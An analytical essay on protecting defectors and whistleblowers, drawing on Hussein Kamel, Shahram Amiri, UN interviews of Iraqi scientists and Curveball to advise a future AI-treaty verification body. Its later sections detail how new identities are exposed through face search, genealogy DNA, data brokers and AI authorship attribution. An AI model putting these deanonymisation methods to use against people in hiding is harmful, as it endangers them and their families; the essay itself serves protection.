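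Kamel's main claim was right, but it took years to reach the public. American and British leaders cited him in 2002 and 2003 when they argued that Iraq was still dangerous. Newsweek then revealed that he had said Iraq's weapons stocks were gone. According to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds*, Newsweek also reported that the inspectors had kept this quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more, and a CIA spokesman called the story "bogus". After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in the early 1990s. Kamel was dead by then and could not correct anyone who quoted him selectively. A verification body should keep a full record of each informant's statements and decide in advance who may release it.

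### How his departure opened Iraq's files

Iraq started to change course before the inspectors met Kamel. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995), published the day before the meeting, reported that Baghdad had dropped a deadline it had set for Ekeus and invited him to visit. Saddam's officials had to assume Kamel would reveal everything he knew, so they tried to confess first and blame him.

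Iraqi officials led the inspectors to crates of documents on Kamel's chicken farm and claimed to have only just discovered them. Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter, told Frontline that the crates held a million pages. *Husayn Kamil* (Francona, 2000) gives a figure of tens of thousands. Iraq also admitted that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax and other biological agents. According to Gellman, the farm's biological papers covered only research and left out how Iraq had turned the agents into weapons. He thought Iraq had usually held back the most important material.

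The disclosures still transformed the inspections. Richard Haass, a foreign policy scholar, told Frontline that they gave UNSCOM "a real lease on life" when critics had been saying there was nothing left to find.

An AI scientist's escape might also push a government into confessing. But Kamel had run the whole programme, and Iraq wanted the inspectors' approval so that the UN would lift sanctions. A government that thought a junior engineer knew about only one site might clear out that site instead of confessing.

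### Six months in Amman

Jordan guarded Kamel well. The Spokesman-Review reported that his party was living on a fortified farm and that he said Iraqi agents had tried to enter Jordan to kill him. Nobody offered him a future, though. He hoped to lead the Iraqi opposition, but he had commanded forces that crushed the 1991 uprisings, and most exiles rejected him. Kanan Makiya, a prominent opponent of Saddam, told The Independent that Jordan should extradite him to stand trial.

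The Independent's *Saddam's prodigals risk road back to Baghdad* argued that Kamel had thrown away his bargaining power by telling everything in his first days in Amman. Once the Americans and their allies had questioned him, they had no reason to take him in. According to the article, they would have found it hard to turn him away if he had refused to talk until he reached London or Washington. This may be too confident, because any Western government would have found it awkward to shelter a man accused of massacres.

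His position in Jordan got steadily worse. According to *Dead on Arrival* (Fedarko 1996), the king moved the families into a palace, then in October asked them to move to more modest housing near the airport. Jordanian security controlled his contacts, and his planned visits to Syria and Saudi Arabia never took place. By early 1996 he was quarrelling constantly with the rest of the party, and a hospital reportedly treated him for exhaustion.

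His wife and sister-in-law wept and pressed their husbands to go back, Fedarko reports, after their mother in Baghdad had given them assurances. They later said in their divorce petition that they had thought they were going to Jordan on holiday. *Saddam's family*, in the Independent, calls the petition obviously biased, but the claim is plausible. Relatives who never agreed to leave may press hardest to return, so a host state should speak to each adult alone before the move, or soon afterwards if there is no time.

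### A pardon or a threat

On 17 February 1996, Kamel wrote to Saddam asking to come home. Go-betweens had been negotiating for several weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam pardons Kamel defectors to Jordan*. Saddam pardoned him, and on 20 February the brothers drove back to Iraq. The Independent's *Iraqi defectors return to Saddam* (1996) reported that most of the 30 people who had fled with Kamel returned with him.

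Three days later Iraq announced that both wives had divorced their husbands, and gunmen stormed the house where the brothers were staying. They killed Kamel, his father and two of his brothers. Frontline reports that a sister and her children were also killed. Iraqi officials blamed angry relatives, but two of the attackers who died received something close to a state funeral. A captured file in the Wilson Center's *Hussein, Kamel al-Majid* collection covers the role of Iraq's General Security Directorate in the killing. Saddam almost certainly ordered or approved it.

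Most evidence from the time suggests that Kamel believed the pardon was real. For *Tapes reveal why Iraqi traitor went back to die*, Fisk (1996) listened to phone calls that a Jordanian journalist had recorded in Kamel's last days abroad. Kamel sounded excited and expected a "positive reply" from Saddam. He said his contacts with Baghdad had never stopped since the day he arrived.

Francona, a retired American intelligence officer, writes instead that the brothers knew the pardon was a sham and went back because Saddam had threatened to kill their extended families if they did not. He names no source. The tapes do not rule this out, since Kamel probably would not have mentioned threats on the telephone while begging for forgiveness, particularly if he suspected that Iraq was listening. The Wilson Center's collection includes Iraqi memos from September 1995 about wiretapping him. Still, the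 evidence for the pardon explanation is much better. Kamel's father was killed even though the brothers returned.

An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1995) had already questioned whether his defection was genuine, partly because Saddam's government would be certain to punish the relatives he left behind if it were. Officials assessing an AI scientist who defects should not treat a family left at home as a sign that a hostile government sent her, because she may have had no way to bring them.

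### Shahram Amiri

Amiri worked at Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran, which has close links to Iran's military. In June 2009 he went on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, leaving his wife and young son in Iran, and disappeared. Iran accused the United States and Saudi Arabia of kidnapping him.

American officials told reporters that Amiri had been a CIA source inside Iran before he defected voluntarily, and that the agency then resettled him under a new identity. The Washington Post reported that the CIA paid him about $5 million.

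Amiri's story kept changing. In June 2010 Iranian state television broadcast a video in which he said that American and Saudi agents had abducted and drugged him, and that he was in Tucson, Arizona. Within hours a second, more polished video appeared online, in which he said he was free, safe and continuing his studies. In a third video later that month, he said he had escaped from American agents and called the second video false.

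In July he walked into the office in Pakistan's Washington embassy that handles Iran's affairs and asked to go home. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, said he had come to the United States freely and was free to leave. On 15 July he landed in Tehran, where officials and his son met him at the airport. There he said the Americans had tortured him and offered him $50 million to stay.

Emails from Clinton's private server, which the State Department released in 2015, give some support to the American account. One, written ten days before he landed, said that "our friend" needed a way out. Another said he had gone to the Iranian office because he was unhappy with how long it was taking to arrange his departure. They suggest that officials were not holding him by then, but they do not show how he reached the United States.

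Iran welcomed Amiri home but later imprisoned him, and in August 2016 it hanged him. A judiciary spokesman said he had passed vital secrets to the United States, which was much closer to the American account than to the one Iranian television had broadcast. But the trial was secret, so the verdict is weak evidence of what he did.

American officials said that Amiri had missed his son and may have feared for his family. His money could not solve either problem, and one official said that sanctions would prevent him from getting it in Iran.

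### What held them to home

| | Hussein Kamel | Shahram Amiri |
|---|---|---|
| Status at home | Head of weapons industries, president's son-in-law | University researcher |
| Family abroad | Wife, children, brother | None |
| Family at home | Father, siblings and wider clan | Wife and young son |
| Money | Lived as the king's guest | About $5 million, reportedly |
| Isolation | Guarded, and shunned by exiles and foreign governments | On his own in an unfamiliar country |
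| Contact with home | Calls and go-betweens throughout | At least one video reached Iranian television |
| Time abroad | 6 months | About 13 months |

The two men differed in rank, wealth and company, but each had close relatives whom his government could reach. The government could use those relatives to put pressure on him without making a threat, by letting a mother phone her daughters or leaving a father to think about his son.

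Guards could not remove that hold. As far as anyone has shown, no Iraqi or Iranian agent harmed either man in his host country. Getting the relatives out would have been the most useful protection. The Security Council tried to allow for this in 2002, when it authorised UN inspectors to take Iraqi scientists abroad with their families. When relatives cannot leave, the host state should help the person keep in touch with them safely. Kamel also had little reason to stay, because no country would take him permanently and he had lost the power that had defined his life.

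We can't tell from two famous cases how often defectors go home, or how often governments kill those who do, because the press covers a dramatic return far more than an uneventful resettlement. The CIA has probably resettled hundreds of defectors, and only a few returns have ever become public. The cases also don't prove that moving more relatives would have worked, especially for Kamel, whose wife and children were with him and wanted to leave.

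### Two Soviet scientists who stayed

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek exposed a violation of an international agreement and never went back to the government they had exposed. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no verification body. The Soviet government then built an enormous secret programme, partly hidden inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

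Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Western governments had thought and included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied the allegations.

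Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped maintain that denial. In 1992 he moved to the United States with his wife and children, and he confirmed Pasechnik's account and added much to it. That year Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had broken the convention.

Both men found work in their own field. Pasechnik joined a British government research centre and later started a biotechnology company. He died of a stroke in 2001. Alibek advised the US government, published a memoir and worked in biodefence. He later spent several years at a university in Kazakhstan, where he was born.

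They were also lucky in their timing. The Soviet Union collapsed before Alibek left and about two years after Pasechnik did, so the state they exposed could no longer pursue them or their relatives. Someone who exposes a secret AI project could not count on a similar collapse.

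## When UN inspectors were asked to take Iraqi scientists abroad

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek each had to find a government that would take them in. In November 2002, the UN Security Council instead gave international inspectors the power to move weapons scientists and their families out of Iraq. This is the closest precedent for an AI verification body that wants to protect its sources. The inspectors held this power for about four months, and there is no sign that they moved anyone.

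Inspectors had been absent from Iraq since December 1998. UNMOVIC (the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission) had replaced UNSCOM and was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, headed UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei headed the IAEA. The US government was preparing for war and argued that scientists who left Iraq would probably reveal more than visits to weapons sites would.

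### What Resolution 1441 provided

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* gave both bodies private access to anyone they wished to interview and let them choose how and where to hold the interviews, "inside or outside of Iraq". They could also "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members". The resolution let the inspectors decide whether to keep Iraqi officials out of the room, which an earlier American draft would have required.

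These terms bound Iraq, but they did not require any other country to issue a visa, host an interview, pay for a flat or grant asylum. The resolution asked states to support the inspectors, for example by recommending people to interview. It did not define "family members", and frightened scientists could still refuse an invitation.

Five arms control specialists had anticipated the gap in a letter to senators, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published in October. They pointed out that only states can grant asylum and protect people from reprisals. They also quoted Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, who thought that 100 green cards would have let the earlier inspectors account for Iraq's weapons quickly.

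### The argument over who would take them

In early December 2002 the Bush administration urged UNMOVIC to seek out defectors. Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists* that some American officials wanted to remove weapons experts by force if they refused to leave. Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was "not serving as a defection agency".

One possible advantage of forcing scientists to go abroad was that a scientist could tell his government he had no choice, much as a subpoena can give a reluctant witness an excuse. But Iraq might not have believed him, and would then have punished his relatives.

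By 19 December both men had moved closer to the American position. According to Gulf News' *Inspectors press U.S. on asylum for scientists*, Blix now called interviews abroad "an option", while ElBaradei said "we will do it" if the scientists and their families would be safe. ElBaradei wanted to start with private interviews inside Iraq and then invite a smaller group of volunteers abroad. He insisted that they be given asylum or, if they chose to go home, be safe there, though no inspector could have guaranteed their safety in Iraq.

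The inspectors pressed the United States to promise asylum to everyone they took out of Iraq, along with their families, but it would not give a blanket assurance. One UN inspection official asked what would happen if a scientist requested asylum and the United States refused because he "just repeated the official line". The inspectors might then have to send him and his family back to Iraq, where they would probably be harmed or killed.

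The number of relatives was another difficulty. Cyprus was a natural place for interviews because UNMOVIC already had an office there and a daily flight to Baghdad. Officials wondered whether Cyprus would issue 42 visas for one scientist's extended family, and whether the United States would then take them all. Nobody had yet made a formal request to Cyprus or to the other two likely hosts, Jordan and Turkey. European diplomats expected the United States to take the refugees, since it was the country pushing for the interviews.

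The figure of 42 may have been only an example, but such a scheme could grow quickly if families were that large. Two families of that size would have used 84 of the 100 places a year that section 7 gives the CIA, and two dozen would have come to about 1,000 people.

Washington made a firmer offer in January 2003. It promised to permanently resettle scientists who provided information on Iraq's secret arms programmes, and some relatives might also qualify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*. Britain and other allies had offered to take some of the scientists. American officials estimated that 18,000 people had worked on Iraq's weapons and that about 500 of them might know something significant. They gave the inspectors a list of 80 to 100 names and wanted Blix to start inviting about two dozen people to Cyprus within a week.

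This promise did not fully answer the inspection official's question, because it covered scientists who provided information about secret programmes. A scientist who said there were none could not be sure it applied to him. Blix remained reluctant, partly because he worried about the scientists' extended families.

### Why scientists refused to talk alone

The inspectors struggled to arrange private interviews even in Baghdad. The United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003) records that by 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people and the IAEA three, and that all of them had refused. One man UNMOVIC invited to a hotel arrived with an Iraqi official and would not speak without a witness, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*.

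Others demanded a tape recorder. A scientist with a witness or a tape could probably prove to his government that he had given nothing away. Without either, he would have no proof, and the privacy of the interview could itself make him look guilty. A verification body that asks to see an AI engineer alone could put her in the same position, even if she has nothing to report. The equal-length visits that Baker and colleagues suggest would reduce this risk.

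On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. Three people who had refused them agreed to them just before Blix and ElBaradei visited Baghdad in February. More people agreed in March, as war approached. The table gives UNMOVIC's running totals.

| Date in 2003 | People asked | Private interviews held |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
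| 18 March (withdrawal) | 54 | 14 |

About a quarter of the requests succeeded, based on the final totals that Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* took from UNMOVIC's last report on the inspections. The inspectors had the same legal right to private interviews throughout, so the change seems to have come from the Iraqi government, which gave its scientists more freedom to accept. In June, Blix (2003) warned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that Iraq's totalitarian regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews".

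The IAEA did somewhat better. Its inspectors interviewed 17 people at places they had chosen, although only two agreed to speak alone and without being taped. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes most of these interviews as a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Even a guarded interview can be useful if inspectors can check the technical details.

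The inspectors also needed to know whom to ask. In December Iraq gave UNMOVIC a list of 393 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Blix called the list inadequate. UNSCOM had interviewed or identified more than 3,500 people in the 1990s, so UNMOVIC could see that many names were missing. A new AI verification body would have no such records to check a government's list against.

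### Whether anyone was interviewed abroad

The IAEA interviewed three Iraqis outside Iraq, but all three were already living in exile. The agency reported that it had not yet taken anyone out of the country for an interview. It had decided where such interviews would take place, whom to invite and what asylum guarantees were necessary, but by then the inspections were about to end.

UNMOVIC was further behind. On 14 February, Blix told the Security Council that all its interviews so far had been in Baghdad. Two weeks later, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) stated that the commission was still examining how to conduct interviews abroad. On 7 March, Blix said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that he would request them "shortly". All international staff left Iraq eleven days later, so UNMOVIC almost certainly interviewed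 nobody abroad.

The delay arose because Blix doubted that moving people was the inspectors' job, the United States took two months to make a firm offer, and few scientists would agree even to private interviews inside Iraq. But the IAEA's experience suggests that willing officials could have settled the practical arrangements in about four months. An AI verification body could agree on a transit country, a host state and a rule about relatives before its first inspection.

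### The bills for 500 scientists

The resolution provided no places for the scientists to resettle. Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter had introduced a bill on 8 October 2002, a month before the Security Council voted, that would have let up to 500 weapons scientists and their families into the United States. Fox News reported that the Senate passed it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year. The bill died because the House of Representatives did not act on it.

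Six senators introduced a new version in January 2003. The U.S. Senate's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) would have created a special visa for people who met these conditions:

- They had worked at any time on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them.
- They had "critical and reliable information" about such a programme and would share it with the US government.
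- Sharing the information had put them in danger or would do so.
- Admitting them would serve the public interest or national security.

The limit of 500 applied only to the scientists. The Attorney General could also admit an unlimited number of their relatives, including spouses, parents and children of any age. That would have solved the American part of the 42-visa problem, but Cyprus would still have had to let the family in first.

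The visa was less generous in other ways. Scientists had to report their whereabouts, answer every American request for information and avoid conviction for any offence punishable by a year or more in prison. Until they became permanent residents, they gave up the right to contest deportation, except by arguing that they would face persecution or torture. The Attorney General decided whether to grant the visa and permanent residence, and no court could review those decisions. Scientists would therefore have depended on official goodwill, as the CIA's defectors do.

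The bill also required applicants to help the US government, but they only had to be people who "may be willing" to help the UN inspectors. Someone who trusted the UN but not the US government could not have qualified. Under an AI agreement, giving evidence to the verification body should be enough to qualify for protection.

The Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) shows that the Senate passed the bill on 20 March. By then the war had begun, and the inspectors had left two days earlier. The bill never became law.

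### Levi's permanent programme

Levi (2004) argued in *Weapons Scientists as Whistle Blowers* that the bill had come too late but that its idea was sound. He wanted the United States to set up a permanent programme for scientists who exposed weapons programmes in any suspect country. He also wanted agreements to protect these scientists under international law, partly so that nobody would see the programme as a mere tool of American intelligence.

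A permanent programme would have solved the timing problem. The Senate passed two bills in about four months, which is quick for a legislature, but still too late for the inspections. Protection under international law is harder to achieve. A treaty would probably not restrain a government that was already hiding weapons, but it could oblige other states to admit the people that government threatened.

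Levi was right to worry about how such a programme would look. The arms control specialists who wrote to senators in 2002 had also openly argued for resettling Iraqi scientists on the grounds that taking even a few dozen nuclear experts would devastate Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme. This might have been a benefit, but it also gave Iraq a reason to treat every invitation as an attempt to steal its experts.

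The same suspicion would be stronger in AI, where a relocated researcher could help a rival build better models. States could reduce it by sending researchers to a country with no leading AI company, or by temporarily barring them from frontier research. A ban would restrict researchers' work to protect the agreement, so they should receive compensation.

### Curveball

While the inspectors struggled to get scientists to talk, Western intelligence services were relying on a story made up by an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom American officials knew by the code name Curveball. He had arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum, and he told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile factories for biological weapons.

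The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports based on it. They did not let CIA officers question him directly until 2004. In October 2002 an American intelligence assessment relied almost entirely on him for its claim that Iraq had such factories. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council.

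UNMOVIC looked for the factories, and Blix told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, before some of the events he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004.

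A US presidential commission concluded the following year that he was a fabricator. It blamed the Defense Intelligence Agency for passing on his reports without trying to check whether they were true. CIA analysts had trusted him too readily because his story fitted what they already believed. Satellite images of one site showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out, but analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception. German intelligence had warned that it could not verify his account, and some CIA officers had doubts, but nobody told Powell.

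The inquiries were less clear about why he lied. Some people suspected that Iraqi exiles had coached him, but the commission reported that the CIA had found no evidence of this. The obvious explanation is that he wanted asylum, but in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He may have had both motives, and screening for people who merely want to emigrate would miss someone who lies for a political cause.

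The way he was handled is a more useful warning than his motives, because any asylum system will attract some liars. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the Americans who relied on his account could not test it. A verification body could face the same problem if a host state's intelligence service looked after its sources. The body should insist on having its own technical experts interview each reporter, and it should tell states which of the reporter's claims it has confirmed.

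### What an honest scientist could have offered

The United States was asking scientists to reveal weapons that Iraq no longer had. An honest expert who reached Cyprus would probably have said that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, which was also the government's official position. American officials might well have concluded that he was still afraid or still loyal, and refused him asylum. Hussein Kamel had told inspectors much the same in 1995 without changing many minds.

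American officials had some reason to be suspicious. Iraq had concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995, and a scientist with relatives in Baghdad might repeat the government's account even in Cyprus. UNMOVIC's later review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, said that proving a negative is very difficult for any country and often "mission impossible". It also said that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 seemed accurate.

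Honest scientists could still have helped, because the dispute was largely about details. Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present and could not produce full records. In February 2003 it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons, and it later sent lists for biological weapons and missiles. Inspectors could have questioned these people separately, compared their accounts and taken samples where they said the material was, but the inspectors had time to interview only a few of them.

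At least one important detail came out only after Saddam's fall. In 2004 Iraqi scientists admitted to American-led investigators that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. If they had felt safe enough to say so a year earlier, inspectors could have tested the ground there. That would have explained some of the missing material, though it might not have prevented the war.

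The offer of asylum made honesty riskier than it needed to be, because it favoured a scientist who described hidden weapons over one who truthfully said there were none. A verification body could avoid this by getting a host state to promise, before the interview, to accept the person whatever they say. Admission would then depend on the danger the interview creates. People who just want to emigrate could not easily exploit the promise, because the inspectors would choose whom to invite.

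Volunteers like Curveball need different treatment because they come forward on their own instead of being selected. The inspection body should check their claims before acting on them, and search as hard for evidence against those claims as for evidence supporting them. An engineer who can show that a suspected training run never took place could be as valuable as one who reports a real violation, and her government might punish her just for agreeing to meet inspectors alone.

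## How long a new identity can last

A host state that takes in a scientist can give her a passport, a birth certificate and a diploma in a new name, but it cannot change her face, fingerprints or DNA, and she will probably keep writing the way she always has. Anyone who links one of these traits to both her old and new names has found her. To protect her, the new identity has to withstand every attempt to make that link for as long as her former government wants to find her.

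### Faces, fingerprints and relatives

Face search software turns a photograph into a string of numbers and looks for other photographs with similar numbers. Someone hunting the scientist could use an old conference photograph to search the websites of schools and employers for the same face. In a test described in *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025), a standard face matcher ranked the right celebrity first for 89 per cent of greyscale photographs. Growing older may not protect the scientist much, since *IDFace* (2025) reports accuracy of about 98 per cent on a test set that shows people at different ages.

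Results like these can overstate how well the technology works. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) found that accuracy at strict settings can be inflated tenfold when the same people appear in the training and test photographs. Strict settings matter most in a large search, because even a system that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million will return about 100 wrong faces from 100 million photographs. But an intelligence service could check 100 people, especially if it knew roughly when the scientist had arrived.

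Facial recognition software may also identify people more easily if they have many photographs online, because developers may have trained it on those pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found faces in about a quarter of 100,000 images sampled from an AI training set scraped from the web.

Border checks can link the scientist's old and new names even if nobody is looking for her. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which started in October 2025, stores facial images and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. If she attends a conference in Paris under her original name and returns two years later with a passport in her new one, the system may show one set of fingerprints under two names. Her host state can correct its own database, but to correct a foreign one it would have to tell another government about her.

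DNA can expose someone who has never taken a test. In 2018 Californian police identified the serial killer Joseph DeAngelo through distant relatives who had put their DNA profiles on a genealogy website. Erlich and colleagues estimated the same year that about 60 per cent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. The figure is probably lower for people from countries where few take such tests. A relocated family is more likely to be exposed when a teenager in the family takes a test and appears on the match list of a cousin back home.

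### Records and children

Data brokers collect and sell addresses, phone numbers, purchases and phone locations. They could connect the scientist's two names if she forwards her post or keeps her old phone number. Even records without names can identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a postcode, birth date and sex single out 87 per cent of Americans, and that four places and times single out 95 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset. A new name therefore protects her much less if she keeps her birth date.

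Stolen government files can stay useful for decades. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. American officials suspected China. The records listed relatives and friends, whom a hostile government could watch for signs of contact with someone living under a new identity.

Children did not choose their family's secret and may struggle to explain it to their friends. A daughter might message her best friend from her old school, or a classmate might post a team photograph with her in it. Witness programmes do not publish figures on how often such messages or photographs expose a family.

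### What AI can learn from a page of text

AI models can now recognise many authors from their writing alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or writing samples, and in most tests no list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The table shows how often the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person.

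| Text | Correct |
|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| A sample of 2,000 of these, with a list of 3,672 reviewers | 76% |
| Reviews for Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Recent papers on language technology (any co-author) | 46% |
| Reddit comments, all users | 31% |
| Reddit comments, users with over 500 recent posts | 69% |

The organisers had never published the ICML reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised who wrote each one. It presumably recognised the reviewers from their other work. It identified the reviewer for 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but for none of those by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

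The journalist Kelsey Piper reports a similar pattern in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of her unpublished writing but could not identify friends who publish little. Given one friend's messages, it named two other people from the same online chat group. A wrong guess like this could still lead investigators to the right laboratory.

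It could also lead them to an innocent person. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence, it was wrong 13 per cent of the time. A government looking for the source of a report might punish an uninvolved colleague.

Scattered facts can identify a writer too. Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. The agents identified 67 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of the names they gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than someone in hiding. The agents also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, though nobody could fully verify those matches.

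Another of their experiments more closely resembles finding someone who has started a new life. They split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later set, with a one-year gap between them, and used AI to match the two. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, the method matched about a third of the users. A relocated scientist would be harder to match if she avoided her old subjects.

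Rewriting a text with AI makes its author somewhat harder to identify. In tests by Desai and colleagues, it cut two models' accuracy in identifying who wrote privately contributed peer reviews from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent. But another model, Claude Opus 5.5, still named an author of 31 per cent of rewritten research papers, down from 35 per cent. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which first profiles an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Five samples were enough for a stable profile, which suggests that an investigator might also need only a few.

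A verification body could avoid circulating a reporter's own wording by having its staff interview her and write up the facts. This would also limit the damage if someone leaked the file, as happened in the Kosovo trials. The facts might still identify her if few people knew them.

### Poteyev in Miami

Aleksandr Poteyev, a colonel in Russia's foreign intelligence service, helped the United States uncover a network of Russian spies in 2010. He fled to America days before the arrests, and a Russian court later sentenced him in absentia to 25 years in prison. According to Neavling, who summarised a New York Times report, Russia learned where he lived after he got a fishing licence and registered to vote in his own name.

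The Moscow Times (2023) reported that in 2019 Russia recruited Hector Alejandro Cabrera Fuentes, a Mexican scientist, to locate the defector. The Independent reported that Russia had stopped members of Fuentes's family from leaving the country, allegedly to force him to help. The US Department of Justice does not name the target but says Fuentes arranged for someone to lease a flat in the target's building. In February 2020 Fuentes went to Miami to record the number plate and parking place of the target's car. Security staff and cameras caught him and his wife photographing the plate. US officers arrested him as he tried to leave for Mexico, and he pleaded guilty.

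Carelessness seems to have exposed Poteyev. The CIA's former resettlement chief said that Russia had nearly found him, but court documents suggest that it already knew which building he lived in. Florida's voter records are largely public, so Russia needed no advanced technology.

### Kuzminov in Villajoyosa

Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian military pilot, flew his helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Spain accuses Russia of gunning down defector* reports that Ukraine paid him $500,000 and that he later lived in Spain as Ihor Schevchenko. On 13 February 2024 the Spanish authorities found him shot dead in a parking garage in Villajoyosa. Euronews' *Russian who defected on army helicopter shot dead in Spain* (2024) reported that police at first took him for a Ukrainian, so his false identity still misled them after his killers had found him.

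Nobody has publicly proved how the killers found him. Sources in Ukrainian military intelligence told the Kyiv Post that he had invited a former girlfriend to visit shortly before his death. Michigan Public (2024) cited reports that he had called her in Russia. Such contact would have given Russian intelligence an easy lead, but the Ukrainian agency had reason to emphasise his mistakes. Its officials had warned him not to leave Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Spain shooting* (2024).

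His face was also well known from a press conference in Kyiv, and he settled in an area popular with Russians and Ukrainians, where a neighbour could have recognised him without any software. Contact with home is the best-supported explanation, but publicity and his choice of town may have contributed.

Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), citing El País, reported that Spanish intelligence had "no doubt" that the Kremlin ordered the killing, although investigators were struggling to find proof.

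The table compares these men with two defectors who also became well known.

| Person | Name after leaving | Time until discovery or attack | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzminov | New | 6 months | Contact with home, unproven |
| Smolenkov | Own | About 2 years | News report and property record |
| Poteyev | Own, on some records | About 9 years | Fishing licence and voter registration |
| Yi Han-yong | New | 15 years | Unknown, though he had published a memoir |

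Four famous failures cannot show how long a typical new identity lasts, because successful ones stay out of the news. All four cases also came before the AI models that Desai and colleagues tested. A family that moves now will have to avoid the same mistakes and cope with much better search tools.

### Shields for an assumed name

A state can stop its own databases from linking someone's two names. Australia does this under its *Identity Verification Services Act 2023*. Banks and government agencies there use national services to check people's documents and faces against official records. The Act lets these services search for one face among many only to protect a "shielded person" or someone associated with them. Shielded people include participants in witness protection and people with legally assumed identities.

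The Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) explains how the shield works through the example of an undercover police officer. An authorised officer submits the person's photograph, and a senior colleague must endorse the request. The search looks for documents with the same face under another name, such as an old driving licence. If it finds one, officials can make it unavailable to identity checks. This matters because organisations used the document-checking service more than 140 million times in 2022.

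A foreign scientist would qualify for this protection only if Australia admitted her to witness protection or authorised an assumed identity. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 24, 2023-24* points out that the law does not define "associated", so it is unclear how far the protection extends beyond her immediate family. The law cannot remove photographs from private search engines or foreign border databases.

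Marking a record as protected can expose the person it is meant to protect. If only 50 people in a licence database have a "restricted" label, anyone who steals the database has a list of 50 people worth investigating. A corrupt clerk could tell from the label alone, without opening the hidden file, that the person had something to hide. Removing the record can also expose the person, because someone who knew them may guess why a licence that was valid last month now produces no match.

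A protected record is safer if it looks ordinary. The host state could keep the link between the old and new names in a separate system, and have searches for the old name silently alert the protection team. If the record needs a visible restriction, the state should apply the same one to many other people, such as judges and victims of domestic abuse. But a spy among the officials who maintain the separate system could still reveal the link.

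Removing data from commercial sites helps only partly. Consumer Reports tested seven paid removal services in 2024, and the services deleted 35 per cent of the listings within four months. Deleting old papers and posts would not remove their content from existing AI models, and people would notice if a well-known researcher's web pages suddenly disappeared.

### Hiding an AI researcher

An established AI researcher leaves an unusually full public trail. Videos of her talks record her face and voice, and her papers and code show how she thinks and writes. Scher estimates that her field has only thousands or tens of thousands of important researchers, so investigators would have a manageable list of candidates. The ICML test shows how much such a list can help.

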